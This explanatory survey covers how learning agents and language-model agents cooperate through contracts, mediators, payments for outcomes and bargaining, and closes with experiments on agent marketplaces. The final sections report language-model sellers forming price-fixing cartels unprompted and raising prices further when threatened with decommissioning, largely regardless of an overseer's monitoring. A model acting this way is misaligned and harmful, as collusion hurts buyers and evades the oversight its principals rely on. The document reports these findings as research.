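Zhu and colleagues also show that a longer term can replace a payment. In another of their games, if only one agent gives way, it loses 1 and the other gains 2. Otherwise, both get 0. An agent therefore has no reason to commit to giving way for a single step. When agents could commit to plans covering several steps, they learned to take turns, and each gained 1 every two steps without any transfer of reward.

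Training also partly shapes these terms. In one version of the method, which was used for the common-pot game, training penalises an agent for proposing plans that leave any agent worse off. The penalty makes good agreements easier to find, but it also gives each agent a reason, beyond its own reward, to consider the others' interests.

### Handing control to a mediator

Language-model agents can hand control to a mediator, a program that acts for any player that delegates its move. In the benchmark by Tewolde and colleagues, players propose mediators and vote on which to use. The mediator's action can depend on how many players have delegated.

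A mediator in the prisoner's dilemma might cooperate if both players delegate to it and defect if only one does. Against a player that delegates, delegating earns 3 and defecting earns 1. Against a player that defects, either choice earns 1, and against one that cooperates without delegating, either choice earns 5. Delegating is therefore never worse than defecting and is sometimes better. The players reach the mutual cooperation that DEAL cannot produce, and neither has to pay the other.

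*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) uses the same idea for trades in a simulated marketplace. If both parties delegate, the mediator carries out the trade and neither can cheat. If only one does, the mediator follows a rule that the agents voted for earlier, while the other party acts freely. According to the agents' instructions, a rule that cancels the trade protects the party that delegated but may discourage agents from using the mediator.

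### How much autonomy the agents give up

A DEAL agent keeps its own goal. During the agreement, the seller acts against that goal, as judged by its own stored values or another network's estimates, and the compensation is meant to make up for the loss. When the agreement ends, the seller goes back to maximising its reward.

The agent also chooses whether to enter the agreement, although it cannot choose between buyers or negotiate the terms. It still has more freedom than the weaker agent in the simplest arrangement that Lu and colleagues describe, where a stronger agent can assign work to a weaker one without its consent.

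During the agreement, neither side chooses its own actions. Unlike the employer in Simon's model, a DEAL buyer cannot give orders, and the program makes the buyer follow its own stored policy even if it has since learned a better one. The seller knows the rule in advance but cannot exclude any action from it, so it has less protection than a worker whose contract excludes the most burdensome task. In Zhu and colleagues' system, an agent also gives up its freedom to act once everyone commits, but it carries out a plan it proposed for itself.

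Neither side can leave a DEAL agreement early, even by paying a penalty. This hardly matters when the term is one step. With a longer term, the buyer can count on the seller to stay out of the way, but the seller has to keep taking its worst action even if a much better opportunity comes up. The formula would raise the seller's compensation for that opportunity only if the stored values reflected it, and the buyer might still be unable to pay before the episode ended.

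## Contracts that change payoffs and leave actions free

A binding agreement can change what an agent's actions earn and still leave the agent free to choose among them. In Cleanup, the game in which apples grow only if somebody cleans the river, an agent that eats apples could agree to transfer some of its reward to another agent for each piece of waste that agent removes. The cleaner could still leave the river at any time, but it would stop receiving the transfers. Christoffersen and colleagues call such an agreement a formal contract. Their theory, which first appeared in *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* (2022), gives conditions under which self-interested agents will sign a contract that is best for the group.

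### Proposing and accepting a contract

A formal contract is a rule, written θ, that moves reward between agents. For every state and every combination of actions, it fixes how much each agent pays or receives, and the amounts always add up to zero. It can also include a single transfer at signing. The augmented game puts a negotiation in front of an ordinary Markov game:

1. One agent, always the same one, proposes a contract from a permitted set.
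2. Every agent accepts or rejects it.
3. The original game begins. If all the agents accepted, agent i receives rᵢ(s,a) + θᵢ(s,a) at each step, where rᵢ is its original reward. If any agent rejected, agent i receives only rᵢ(s,a).

The augmented game is also a Markov game, so agents can learn what to propose and accept the same way they learn to act. The contract lasts until the game ends. The environment makes the transfers, so an agent cannot break the contract, but it can always choose an action that costs it money.

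In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0), suppose the contract makes a defector pay 2.5 to the other agent. As with the fines in the action market, cooperation is then dominant and each agent gets 3. The agents now also decide whether to accept the fine. If either rejects it, both defect and get 1, so both do better by accepting.

The proposer can do better by adding a signing fee of 2, payable to itself. The other agent then ends up with 3 − 2 = 1, the same as it would get by rejecting, and the proposer gets 5. If the proposer instead arranged to defect while the other agent cooperated, it would get at most 4, because that outcome is worth only 5 in total and the other agent still needs 1. It therefore proposes mutual cooperation. When agents made separate promises, by contrast, each could gain by cutting its own promise and defecting.

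### Why the proposer wants the largest total

Christoffersen and colleagues prove that this works in any Markov game where the agents observe the full state. If the set of permitted contracts is rich enough, every subgame-perfect equilibrium of the augmented game is jointly optimal, meaning that it produces the highest possible sum of the agents' expected discounted rewards. The proof has four steps:

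1. Each agent can secure its rejection value, which is what it would get in the original game, by refusing to sign. The proposer can therefore get at most the highest possible total minus the other agents' rejection values. In the example above, this is 6 − 1 = 5.
2. Some contract gives the proposer exactly that amount. It names a jointly optimal set of policies, fines any agent that departs from its policy by more than the agent could gain, and uses signing fees to bring the others down to their rejection values.
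3. The other agents are indifferent between accepting and rejecting this contract, so they might reject it. But the proposer could then win them over by offering slightly more, and however little it added, half as much would also have been enough. It would have no best offer, so there is no equilibrium in which they reject.
4. The proposer can reach its limit only if the total is as large as possible, because the others never accept less than their rejection values. Its own interest therefore leads it to the joint optimum.

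The theorem concerns the agents' total payoff, not how it is divided. The proposer takes the whole surplus, which Christoffersen and colleagues consider harmless for a fleet of robots that has to agree on locations but clearly unfair in other settings.

The fines may also have to be very large. The theorem allows transfers of up to Rmax/(1 − γ), where Rmax is the largest reward available in one step and γ is the discount factor. If Rmax is 1 and γ is 0.99, that comes to 100, as much as an agent could earn in the entire game. An agent facing such a fine is formally free to choose its actions, but only one choice makes sense, so its real freedom is the ability to veto the contract.

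### Tests in Cleanup and four other games

The contracts in the experiments were much simpler than the ones in the proof. The researchers decided what each contract would pay for, and the agents chose only the amount, θ.

| Game | Source of the dilemma | Contract |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma for n agents | Defecting always pays | A defector pays θ (0 to n), split among the others |
| Public goods | Investments grow by 20%, but everyone shares the return | An agent pays θ (0 to 1.2) for each unit it doesn't invest |
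| Harvest | Apples grow back more slowly where few remain | An agent pays θ (0 to 10) for eating an apple with fewer than four others nearby |
| Cleanup | Cleaning earns nothing | The others pay θ (0 to 0.2) for each piece of waste an agent removes |
| Emergency Merge | Slow cars hold up an ambulance | The ambulance pays each car θ (0 to 100) per unit of distance the car is behind it at the merge, and cars in front pay the ambulance |

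In the public goods game with eight agents, an agent that invests 1 gets back 1.2/8 = 0.15. A contract with θ above 0.85 therefore makes investing worthwhile. In Emergency Merge, the ambulance loses 100 for each step of delay, while a car loses 1. Self-interested cars gain nothing by letting the ambulance pass, so they will wait only if it pays them.

Christoffersen and colleagues trained groups of two, four and eight agents with PPO, the policy-learning algorithm that Schmid also used. They compared contracts with three alternatives. In joint training, one program chose all the agents' actions to maximise their total reward. In separate training, each agent maximised its own reward. In gifting, agents could also give reward to one another at any step without a contract.

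Contracts produced the highest possible total reward in the prisoner's dilemma at all three group sizes, while separate training and gifting produced far less. Gifting fails because of the commitment problem. In Emergency Merge, contracts did about as well as joint training and much better than separate training.

In Harvest and Cleanup, agents that learned about contracts through ordinary training did poorly, particularly in larger groups. With MOCA, a training method designed for contracts, groups of four and eight did at least as well as under joint training, and often much better. With two agents, the games are barely dilemmas because the grid is wide enough for them to avoid each other. At that size, joint training did about as well as MOCA in both games, and so did separate training in Harvest.

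Christoffersen and colleagues point out that joint training, which maximises the total reward directly, has to search a number of combinations that grows exponentially with the number of agents. This may help explain why self-interested agents with contracts did better. The contracts may also have made learning easier. A cleaner with a contract earns something as soon as it removes waste, whereas jointly trained agents have to discover that cleaning leads to apples later and elsewhere. Some of the advantage over joint training may therefore come from the researchers' knowledge of what to pay for. The comparison with separate training has the same weakness.

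### Why ordinary learning fails and how MOCA helps

An agent can judge a contract only by what happens after the agents sign it, and early in training none of them knows how to respond to one. Suppose an agent in Cleanup offers 0.2 for each piece of waste cleaned before the others have learned to clean. Few apples grow, so the offer looks worthless. The proposer then tries other contracts, so the agents get little more practice with the one that would have worked. Christoffersen and colleagues suggest that these unreliable early estimates bias the search for contracts. An agent could presumably also learn to reject a good contract after a bad early experience, which would make the problem worse.

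MOCA (Multi-Objective Contract Augmentation Learning) trains agents to act before it trains them to negotiate. For the first nine-tenths of training, it imposes randomly chosen contracts on the agents. They learn how to behave under each contract and, from that, how much the contract is worth to them. MOCA then freezes this behaviour and uses the remaining tenth to train the agents to propose, accept and reject contracts.

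Unanimity makes the second phase difficult in large groups. If seven agents each accept a contract with probability one half, all seven accept less than 1% of the time, so the proposer learns almost nothing about the contract. During training, MOCA therefore counts the votes of only two randomly chosen agents besides the proposer, which raises the acceptance rate to 25%.

MOCA did worse than ordinary learning in the public goods game. Agents learn to invest everything so easily in this game that they usually judge a contract correctly early on, and practising with random contracts wastes time. MOCA's first phase may also be hard to arrange in the real world, because agents with different owners would have to train together, perhaps in a shared simulator, under thousands of contracts that none of them had agreed to.

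### Binding actions without changing payoffs

Zhu and colleagues' agents need no transfers. Each agent proposes its own action, then decides whether to commit to the joint plan. Zhu and colleagues train them with differentiable commitment learning (DCL), in which an agent calculates how a small change in its proposal would affect the others' probability of committing, and thus its own reward, then adjusts the proposal accordingly. It can use the others' actual policies or its own estimates of them. In the prisoner's dilemma, agents reached cooperation both ways, though less smoothly with estimates.

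Zhu and colleagues prove that committing to mutual cooperation is an equilibrium in their version of the prisoner's dilemma, and that both agents prefer it to any other equilibrium. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium because an agent gains nothing by proposing to cooperate if its partner always proposes to defect. The formal contracting theorem, by contrast, rules out every inefficient equilibrium.

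The results in training were the opposite. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, the contract-based agents that ended up defecting used MOCA. They played a prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs that Christoffersen and colleagues use to explain their contracts. In the original experiments, every available contract was a fine for defecting, and the agents chose only its size. Zhu and colleagues did not limit contracts to such fines.

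This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees that a good contract exists and that perfectly rational agents will choose it, but not that learning agents will find it. A richer set of contracts is more likely to contain a good one but takes longer to search. In *Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues (2024) show that richer sets lead to higher total reward in equilibrium, even when agents see only part of the state. They conclude that choosing the set is a problem of exploration, not incentives.

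DCL also did better than MOCA in a game where two agents start at opposite ends of a line. Each step, an agent gains 1 for every square it has advanced and loses 2 for every square the other agent has advanced. An agent always earns more by advancing, but if both advance three squares, each loses 3 per step. Unlike agents using MOCA, a mediator or no agreement, DCL agents learned to stay where they started, which gives both zero.

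However, a plan without transfers has to benefit everyone who commits to it. The cars in Emergency Merge would never commit to waiting, and an agent in Cleanup would not agree to do all the cleaning, as Christoffersen and colleagues point out about an earlier kind of binding contract. Agents that could commit to long plans might take turns at cleaning, but taking turns doesn't help an agent that always has the worse role.

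### When the assumptions fail

The formal contracting theorem holds only if a third party makes the transfers. If a defector could refuse to transfer the 2.5, it would keep its 5, and the game would again be the original prisoner's dilemma.

The set of contracts must also include one that changes payoffs enough to make cooperation the better choice. Suppose the largest permitted fine in the prisoner's dilemma were 1.5. Defecting against a cooperator would earn 3.5, still more than the 3 from cooperating, while cooperating against a defector would earn 1.5, more than the 1 from defecting. The game would become Chicken, and one agent would defect while the other cooperated. Their total would be 5, compared with 2 if both defected and 6 if both cooperated.

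Unanimous acceptance protects each agent from a contract that would make it worse off. It also prevents free-riding, because the whole contract fails if one agent refuses. In the public goods game with eight agents, each gains 0.2 if all eight sign and invest 1. But if the contract could go ahead with seven, an agent that stayed out would receive 7 × 0.15 = 1.05 without investing anything. The other seven would still gain 0.05 each, so they might well go ahead, and every agent would then want to be the one that stayed out.

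The theorem also fails if two or more agents can make proposals at different points in the game. An agent that receives an offer gets only its rejection value, so it has a reason to raise that value beforehand. Christoffersen and colleagues explain that the first proposer may choose a contract that steers the game towards states where its own rejection value will be high, even if this lowers the agents' total payoff.

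Finally, the contract has to depend on information that shows who deviated. This can be everyone's actions, or the states before and after each step if the change of state identifies the deviator. If two agents work at the river and only the total amount of waste is observable, that total doesn't show which of them is shirking.

### Paying for outcomes when actions are hidden

A buyer that can't observe an action can still pay for the result, as Kraus's US robot did on Mars. *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues, 2024) extends this idea to jobs that take many steps. At each step, a principal offers an agent a payment for each possible outcome. The agent then chooses an action, which the principal does not observe. The action affects the outcome, which determines both the payment and the next state.

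In the running example, a good outcome is worth about 1.56 to the principal. The agent can make it 90% likely at a cost of 0.8, or leave it at 10% for free. With no later steps to consider, a payment of 1 for a good outcome is just enough to make the effort worthwhile, since the agent expects 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1 with effort and 0.1 without it. The principal then expects to keep 0.5, compared with about 0.16 if it paid nothing.

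The agent gains 0.1 because payments can never be negative, a condition economists call limited liability. The principal cannot charge a signing fee to recover the 0.1, whereas the proposer of a formal contract could. Limited liability also makes an acceptance stage unnecessary in this example, because an agent that ignores the offer is no worse off.

Ivanov and colleagues find the equilibrium by alternately computing the agent's best responses to the principal's current offers and the principal's best offers given those responses. For a job with T steps, this reaches a subgame-perfect equilibrium in at most T + 1 rounds. The first rounds settle the final step, where neither side has future payoffs to consider, and later rounds work backwards to the start.

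When the game is unknown, both sides use Q-learning. The agent's value for an action is the payment it expects now plus Q̄(s,a), the value of everything else. The principal chooses a target action and calculates the smallest payments that make it the agent's best choice. If outcomes reveal actions, the smallest payment is the agent's highest Q̄ minus its Q̄ for the target action. DEAL's compensation formula works the same way, with the seller's worst action as the target.

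Ivanov and colleagues also tested a principal with two agents in a version of the Coin Game. An agent earned 1 for a coin of its own colour and 0.2 for one of the other colour. The principal aimed first to maximise the agents' total reward and second to spend as little as possible. It learned to produce the best possible total by paying out just over 30% of it. New agents that learned independently under its payments did almost as well and followed its recommendations in 80 to 90% of states.

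Paying out the same proportion at a constant rate worked much worse, because it overpaid in some states and underpaid in others. Ivanov and colleagues present this constant rate as the core of earlier contract methods. But it represents formal contracts poorly, since they pay for particular actions and are closer to the principal's targeted payments.

In this multi-agent version, a benevolent outsider pays for the cooperation, rather than the agents paying each other. The principal also had access to the agents' value estimates while it was learning, whereas a buyer dealing with another company's agent would have to infer them from its behaviour.

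### What no contract can cover

Paying by outcome still requires outcomes that a contract can describe and someone can verify. *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* (Huang, Tharas and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when that isn't possible. It draws on the economic theory of incomplete contracts, which deals with agreements that leave out some relevant circumstances.

Suppose a contract for a delivery robot cannot distinguish fragile parcels, which are best handled carefully, from sturdy ones, which are best handled quickly. The contract has to offer the same payments in both cases, so it can't give a self-interested robot a reason to be careful only with the fragile parcels. Huang and colleagues call a set of circumstances incontractible when the contract treats them alike but no single choice of actions is best in all of them.

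Their main theorem shows that self-interested agents always fall short of the highest expected total if every available set of rules leaves some chance of a situation in which no best outcome is an equilibrium. The shortfall is at least the probability of the least likely circumstance multiplied by the smallest loss that any wrong choice of actions causes. For example, if the two kinds of parcel are equally likely and every wrong choice lowers the parties' total by at least 2, they lose at least 1 on average.

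If every set of rules fails somewhere, the average result must be below the best, so the argument depends on how often that assumption holds. Huang and colleagues accept that it fails when contracts can cover everything, or when unlimited payments can depend on the right outcome. Their result is therefore compatible with the formal contracting theorem, which allows a contract to depend on every state and action. They regard such complete contracts as unrealistic, and for most real work they are probably right.

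Their proposed remedy is to make agents prosocial. If W is the sum of everyone's payoffs, a prosocial agent maximises

uᵢ + λW,

where uᵢ is its own payoff and λ is above zero. In the prisoner's dilemma used here, an agent facing a cooperator gets 3 + 6λ by cooperating and 5 + 5λ by defecting, so it cooperates once λ reaches 2. Against a defector, λ has to reach only one third.

Huang and colleagues prove three results about such agents:

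- If the agents can tell which outcome is best, and no agent can gain by deviating without lowering the total, a large enough λ makes that outcome an equilibrium in every circumstance.
- A best outcome that is already an equilibrium among self-interested agents remains one for any λ.
- In a dilemma where defection is dominant, each agent's own payoff is higher at the best cooperative outcome than at any self-interested equilibrium.

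The first result helps with incomplete contracts only if the agents know more than the contract can express; for example, the robot has to know that the parcel is fragile. The third result compares a world where everyone cooperates with one where nobody does, so it does not imply that an agent gains by becoming prosocial alone. In the prisoner's dilemma, a lone prosocial agent with λ = 2 would cooperate with a defector and get 0.

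Huang and colleagues tested these ideas on five language models. In one set of games, each agent chose whether to cooperate or defect and whether to put in high or low effort, but a contract could depend only on the first choice. The table gives the average score in the prisoner's dilemma version, where 100 means the agents always reached the outcome with the highest total payoff.

| Agents' instructions | No contract | Agreement without enforcement | Enforced contract |
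|---|---|---|---|
| **Maximise own payoff** | 0.0 | 10.4 | 38.9 |
| **No instruction about whose payoff to maximise** | 9.2 | 88.7 | 87.3 |
| **Maximise the group's payoff** | 99.5 | 100.0 | 99.9 |

Agents with selfish instructions cooperated 82% of the time under an enforced contract, but often with low effort, which the contract could not penalise. When effort was not part of the game, their shortfall relative to prosocial agents fell from 60 points to a statistically insignificant 16, which fits the theory well. The bottom row is weaker evidence, because telling a model to maximise the group's payoff comes close to telling it to cooperate.

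The most surprising result is in the middle row, where agents without either instruction did almost as well with an agreement as prosocial agents did, even when nothing enforced it. Huang and colleagues estimated λ from the models' play in simpler games without contracts. It was at or near zero for four of the five models and clearly above zero only for the much older GPT-4o. They conclude that models need deliberate prosocial training or instructions. But a model that acts selfishly without an agreement may still keep one it has made, so an agreement may be enough for these models in many cases.

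Prosociality had a clearer advantage in a second test, in which agents fished from a shared pond for several months. Prosocial instructions raised the group's total gain by about 120 on average. When fish stocks grew back at a steady rate, unenforced agreements raised it by about 32, while enforced contracts lowered it by about 28 because the agents set their catch limits too low. Selfish agents tried to exceed the enforced limits in 28% of rounds.

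### Whether prosocial agents are still self-interested

An agent with λ above zero gives weight to others' rewards, so it is not strictly self-interested, but it can have the same incentives as a self-interested agent that has traded shares of its reward. With λ = 2, an agent weights its own payoff by 3 and the other's by 2. Two self-interested agents that swap 40% of their rewards weight them in the same ratio, 0.6 to 0.4. This is the smallest swap that makes cooperation dominant in the prisoner's dilemma. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) derives such thresholds for how much reward agents must exchange to resolve a dilemma.

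An agent that swaps shares receives something in return and goes back to its earlier incentives when the deal ends, whereas a prosocial agent has a different goal from the start, given by its designer, and keeps it even when its partner gives nothing back.

A prosocial agent still prefers a better price, because a payment between two parties doesn't change W. But it will also accept some deals that lose money, which its owner may not be willing to pay for. For example, if a job costs the agent 1 and gives the other side 3, W rises by 2, so an agent with λ above one half will do the job without payment.

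Selfish agents can exploit this willingness, and Huang and colleagues report that a single one can make cooperation collapse. They suggest that agents could inspect one another's code and cooperate only with those that are verifiably prosocial. To make cooperation credible, the agents would again need something outside themselves, in this case a reliable way to check that an agent runs the code it shows.

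## How the price is agreed, and who gains

A contract can make cooperation worthwhile for every agent without settling who gets most of the benefit. Under the formal contracts in the previous section, one agent proposes and the others can only accept or reject, so the proposer takes the whole surplus. When both sides can make offers, they have to bargain over how to split it.

### Sharing the gain from giving way

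Suppose two agents need the same machine, which shuts down for 8 steps after each use. Waiting costs agent A 0.5 a step and agent B 0.1. B reaches the machine first, so without a deal B uses it and A waits, which costs A 4. If B lets A go first, A saves 4 and B loses 0.8, so the surplus is 4 − 0.8 = 3.2. Both agents gain if A pays B any price between 0.8 and 4. A price of 0.8, which is what exact compensation under DEAL would come to, gives A the whole surplus, while a price of 4 gives it all to B.

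In 1950, John Nash proposed a way to pick a single outcome in such cases. He started from four conditions, which Schmid, Belzner and colleagues set out in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Bargaining under Risk and Asymmetric Information*:

- The agents never settle on an outcome if another would make both better off.
- Measuring an agent's utility on a different scale does not change the outcome.
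- Agents in identical positions get identical results.
- Removing options that the agents would not have chosen does not change their choice.

The only rule that meets all four conditions picks the outcome with the largest product of the agents' gains over what each would get without a deal. At a price p, A gains 4 − p and B gains p − 0.8. These gains always add up to 3.2, so their product is largest when they are equal. At p = 2.4, each agent gains 1.6.

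### Outside options and patience

The price of 2.4 depends on B having reached the machine first. If a coin toss would otherwise decide who goes first, A expects to lose 2 without a deal and B expects to lose 0.4. The price must then be between 0.4 and 2, and an equal split makes it 1.2. If A is first, it pays nothing. A also pays less if it has an alternative. If B is first but A could use another machine at a cost of 2, A will pay at most 2 for B to give way, and the equal-split price falls to 1.4.

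When bargaining takes time, an agent gets a larger share of the surplus if it is more patient. Suppose A and B take turns making offers, starting with A. After each refusal, a gain is worth only a fraction a of its previous value to A, and a fraction b to B. A has to offer B just enough that B gains nothing by refusing and making the next offer, and B faces the same problem on its turn. If both reason this way, A gets a fraction (1 − b)/(1 − ab) of the surplus. With a and b both at 0.9, A gets 53% and pays about 2.32. If a falls to 0.8, A gets only 36% and pays about 2.86. An agent with an urgent job therefore pays more, even if the job is worth no more to it.

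### Risk and private information

A risk-averse agent prefers a certain 0.5 to an even chance of 0 or 1. In bargaining, it would rather accept a small gain than risk losing the deal by holding out for a larger one. If B's utility is the square root of its gain and A is risk neutral, Nash's rule lowers the price from 2.4 to about 1.87.

Schmid and colleagues found the same effect in learning agents. Two agents started in opposite corners of a grid and claimed each cell they stepped on. If either stepped on a cell the other had already claimed, bargaining broke down and both got −1. Otherwise, each received a reward equal to its share of the cells. The risk-averse agents judged an action by the average of its worst outcomes rather than the average of all its outcomes. The full test, described in Schmid's dissertation, used a 4 × 4 grid and 64 pairings of risk-aversion levels, each trained ten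 times for 120,000 episodes. An agent's share tended to fall as it became more risk averse and to rise as its rival became more risk averse.

These agents bargained by moving around, without exchanging offers, and the more cautious one may simply have avoided cells its rival might reach. Their risk aversion also differs from the kind in Nash's theory. The matching result is therefore mildly encouraging for the theory.

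Private information can prevent a deal. Suppose B's waiting cost is either 0.1 or 0.4 a step, with equal probability, and only B knows which. B then needs either 0.8 or 3.2 to give way. If A can make one final offer, offering 3.2 always succeeds and gains A 0.8. Offering 0.8 gains A 3.2 half the time and nothing otherwise, an average of 1.6, so A offers 0.8. B refuses if its waiting cost is high, even though giving way would still have created a surplus of 0.8. Asking B about its waiting cost doesn't help, because B gains by claiming that it is high.

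In Schmid's second experiment, a seller and a buyer each chose a price, and the sale went ahead at the buyer's price if it was at least as high as the seller's. A low-quality item was worth 0.1 to the seller and 0.3 to the buyer, and a high-quality item was worth 0.4 and 0.6. Every sale would have created a surplus of 0.2, but only the seller could see the quality. Sales failed most often when the two qualities were about equally likely.

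The payoffs can explain why high-quality items sometimes go unsold. A bid of 0.1 wins only low-quality items, while a bid of 0.4 wins both kinds. If half the items are high-quality, a buyer who bids low gains 0.2 half the time, or 0.1 on average. A buyer who bids high loses 0.1 on each low-quality item and gains 0.2 on each high-quality one, or 0.05 on average. The low bid is better, so high-quality items go unsold. Once more than 60% of items are high-quality, the high bid is better and every item can sell. This threshold falls as the buyer values high quality more. This fits Schmid's results across 77 settings, where a higher valuation led to more sales, mainly when high-quality items were common.

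George Akerlof described a more extreme version in which buyers cannot tell good used cars from bad ones. They offer too little for a good car, so the owners of good cars withdraw, and the market can collapse. An agent that hires another for a short job faces a similar problem if it cannot judge the other's ability in advance.

### Selling information

An agent with better information can also sell it. In *Information and Contract Design for Repeated Interactions between Agents with Misaligned Incentives*, Sreenivas and Larson (2026) paired a receiver with a sender on a 10 × 10 grid containing apples and diamonds. The receiver moved around the grid collecting both, but its goal was to collect apples. It could see either one or five cells in each direction. The sender could see the whole grid but could only give advice.

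Before each episode, the sender proposed a linear contract, under which it would receive a fixed fraction of the receiver's reward. The proposal specified that fraction and how often the sender would recommend the receiver's best move instead of its own favourite. The receiver could accept or act alone, but could not make a counteroffer. The table shows average rewards per episode when the sender also wanted only apples.

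| Receiver's view | Receiver alone | Free advice (receiver, sender) | Paid advice (receiver, sender) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One cell each way** | −20.8 | 53.7, 53.7 | 6.3, 78.5 |
| **Five cells each way** | 11.7 | 53.7, 53.7 | 20.1, 81.0 |

The price depends on what the receiver could earn alone. The sender could ask for 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100% of the reward. A receiver with the wider view would keep about 21.5 of its 53.7 if it paid 60%, but only 10.7 if it paid 80%, which is less than it could earn alone. When interests were reasonably well aligned, the sender learned to ask this receiver for 60%. A receiver with the narrow view was better off paying almost any price than acting alone, and the sender asked it for 80% or more.

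Contracts sometimes improved the advice. In one setting, the sender valued a diamond at 0.87 and an apple at 0.5. When its advice was free, it steered a receiver with the narrow view towards diamonds. With a contract, the sender earned a share of the receiver's reward for apples, and the receiver collected 46 apples per episode instead of 31. But the receiver's own reward fell from 11.0 to 3.8 because the sender took so much of it.

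The contracts mostly redistributed reward between the two agents without increasing the total. When the published averages are added up, the agents together earned less with contracts than with free advice in all twelve combinations of visibility and misalignment, although some of the differences were tiny. The largest drop, from 107 to 85, came when both agents wanted only apples and the receiver had the narrow view. Perhaps the receiver sometimes rejected the sender's terms and then had to find apples alone. Free advice is a demanding comparison, however, because a sender that loses reward by advising would need something in return.

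### Stronger and weaker bargainers

Nash's rule assumes that both sides bargain equally well. Language models do not, and the difference can cost their owners money.

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents bought and sold personal belongings for 69 of the company's employees. Claude first interviewed each person about what they wanted to trade and at what prices. The agents then negotiated in an online channel without consulting anyone. Anthropic ran the market four times, twice with Claude Opus 4.5 for everyone and twice with each person having an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. The employees exchanged actual goods after only one run, an all-Opus market in which the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

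For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are substantial because the median price was only $12. A broken folding bike, with the same owner and buyer in both runs, sold for $38 when Haiku was the seller and $65 when Opus was. Opus agents also completed about two more deals per person than Haiku agents. Anthropic notes that the estimated price differences cover only completed deals, so they could be too high if Opus was better at finding good opportunities.

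People did not seem to notice the difference, and an owner who cannot tell that an agent bargains badly has no reason to replace it. People rated the fairness of deals at 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku, on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the results of their Opus run and 11 preferred those of their Haiku run, a difference that could easily be chance.

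Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect. Sellers who gave this instruction got about $6 more per item, but almost all of that came from their higher asking prices. The participants were colleagues trading things they wanted to get rid of, so tactics may matter more in deals between companies.

A buyer can also do badly by not bargaining at all. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) simulated a market in which assistant agents ordered meals or hired contractors for customers, and other agents made proposals for competing businesses. The assistants were told to meet every requirement at the lowest price. Depending on the model and the market, they accepted the first proposal 60 to 100% of the time and rarely the third. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always took the first in some conditions. GPT-4.1 came closest to comparing offers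 when hiring contractors, but it still chose the first 60% of the time and the third 13%.

Another seller's offer gives the buyer an outside option, but it lowers the price only if the buyer waits to see it. When buyers take the first acceptable offer, sellers gain more by replying quickly than by charging less. In the machine example, an agent that did this would accept a price of 3.9, because paying it is better than waiting.

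When Bansal and colleagues increased the number of search results from three to 100, customers' total benefit fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they saw. Bansal and colleagues suggest that longer lists led agents to contact unsuitable businesses more often and then accept their early proposals. All of these models are more than a year old, and newer ones may be less quick to accept early proposals.

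### Gains at an outsider's expense

In the machine example, the surplus comes from waiting time that A no longer wastes. When sellers collude, the surplus comes from their customers, as it did in the pricing game by Wu and colleagues, where two firms colluded. Suppose a job costs each of two sellers 1 to do and is worth 3 to a buyer. If the sellers compete, each has a reason to undercut the other until the price is close to 1. If they agree to charge 3 and take turns, each gains an average of 1 per job, and the buyer loses the gain of almost 2 that it would have had under competition.

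Sellers competing on price face a prisoner's dilemma in which undercutting is defection. The messages, repeated dealings and enforceable contracts that help agents share a machine can therefore also help sellers keep prices high. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) defines collusion as secretive cooperation that harms another party. A cartel is a group of competitors that colludes to limit competition and shares the profits.

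Language-model sellers with a message channel often propose price-fixing agreements without prompting. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), three sellers that could communicate followed one another's price increases in one experiment and agreed from the outset to fix prices in another. A forum post, *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models*, reports auctions with three sellers, three buyers and eight rounds, in which the agents could send messages or stay silent. Sellers proposed minimum prices, told others not to undercut them, and took turns winning the best trade.

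The model o3 read the records and scored each agent's conduct for illegality. Grok 4 scored at least 7 out of 10 in 75% of games, o3 itself in 51%, Claude Opus 4 in 36% and Grok 3 Beta in 19%. The instruction to maximise profit, and the statement that a separate system handled risk checks, may have encouraged this behaviour. o3 also counted deals between a seller and a buyer towards these scores. In one, a Claude Opus 4 seller agreed to ask 40 while the buyer bid 64, so they traded at 52. A seller and a buyer settling on a price is ordinary bargaining, which harms others only if it shuts out somebody with a better offer.

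A price agreement does not always raise sellers' profits. Agrawal and colleagues ran auctions with five sellers, who valued each lot of metal at $80, and five buyers, who valued it at $100. They took $90 as the competitive price. GPT-4.1 sellers who could message one another asked for more and traded at an average of $90.52, compared with $87.71 for sellers who could not. But their total profit was $451, compared with $613 for the sellers who could not communicate. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the difference may be due to chance. If the difference is real, the sellers lost more from missed sales than they gained from higher prices. Each missed sale also wasted $20 that the buyer and seller could have shared.

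Pressure had a larger effect than the chance to talk. When a message from the chief executive threatened to decommission sellers with poor margins, the average price rose to $96.26. On its own, a warning that an overseer was reading the sellers' messages reduced the average to $86.24. With both the threat and the warning, the average was $96.16, so the warning made almost no difference to sellers under pressure.

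### High prices without an agreement

Banning messages between sellers would not prevent all collusion. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) starts from an earlier finding that language-model sellers can reach prices above the competitive level when they see only past prices and sales. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how well such prices persist when the sellers differ, using DeepSeek-R1 agents that could not send messages.

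| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient sellers | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with less data on its rival's prices | 7% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient sellers | 36% |
| Four patient sellers | 11% |
| Five patient sellers | 3% |

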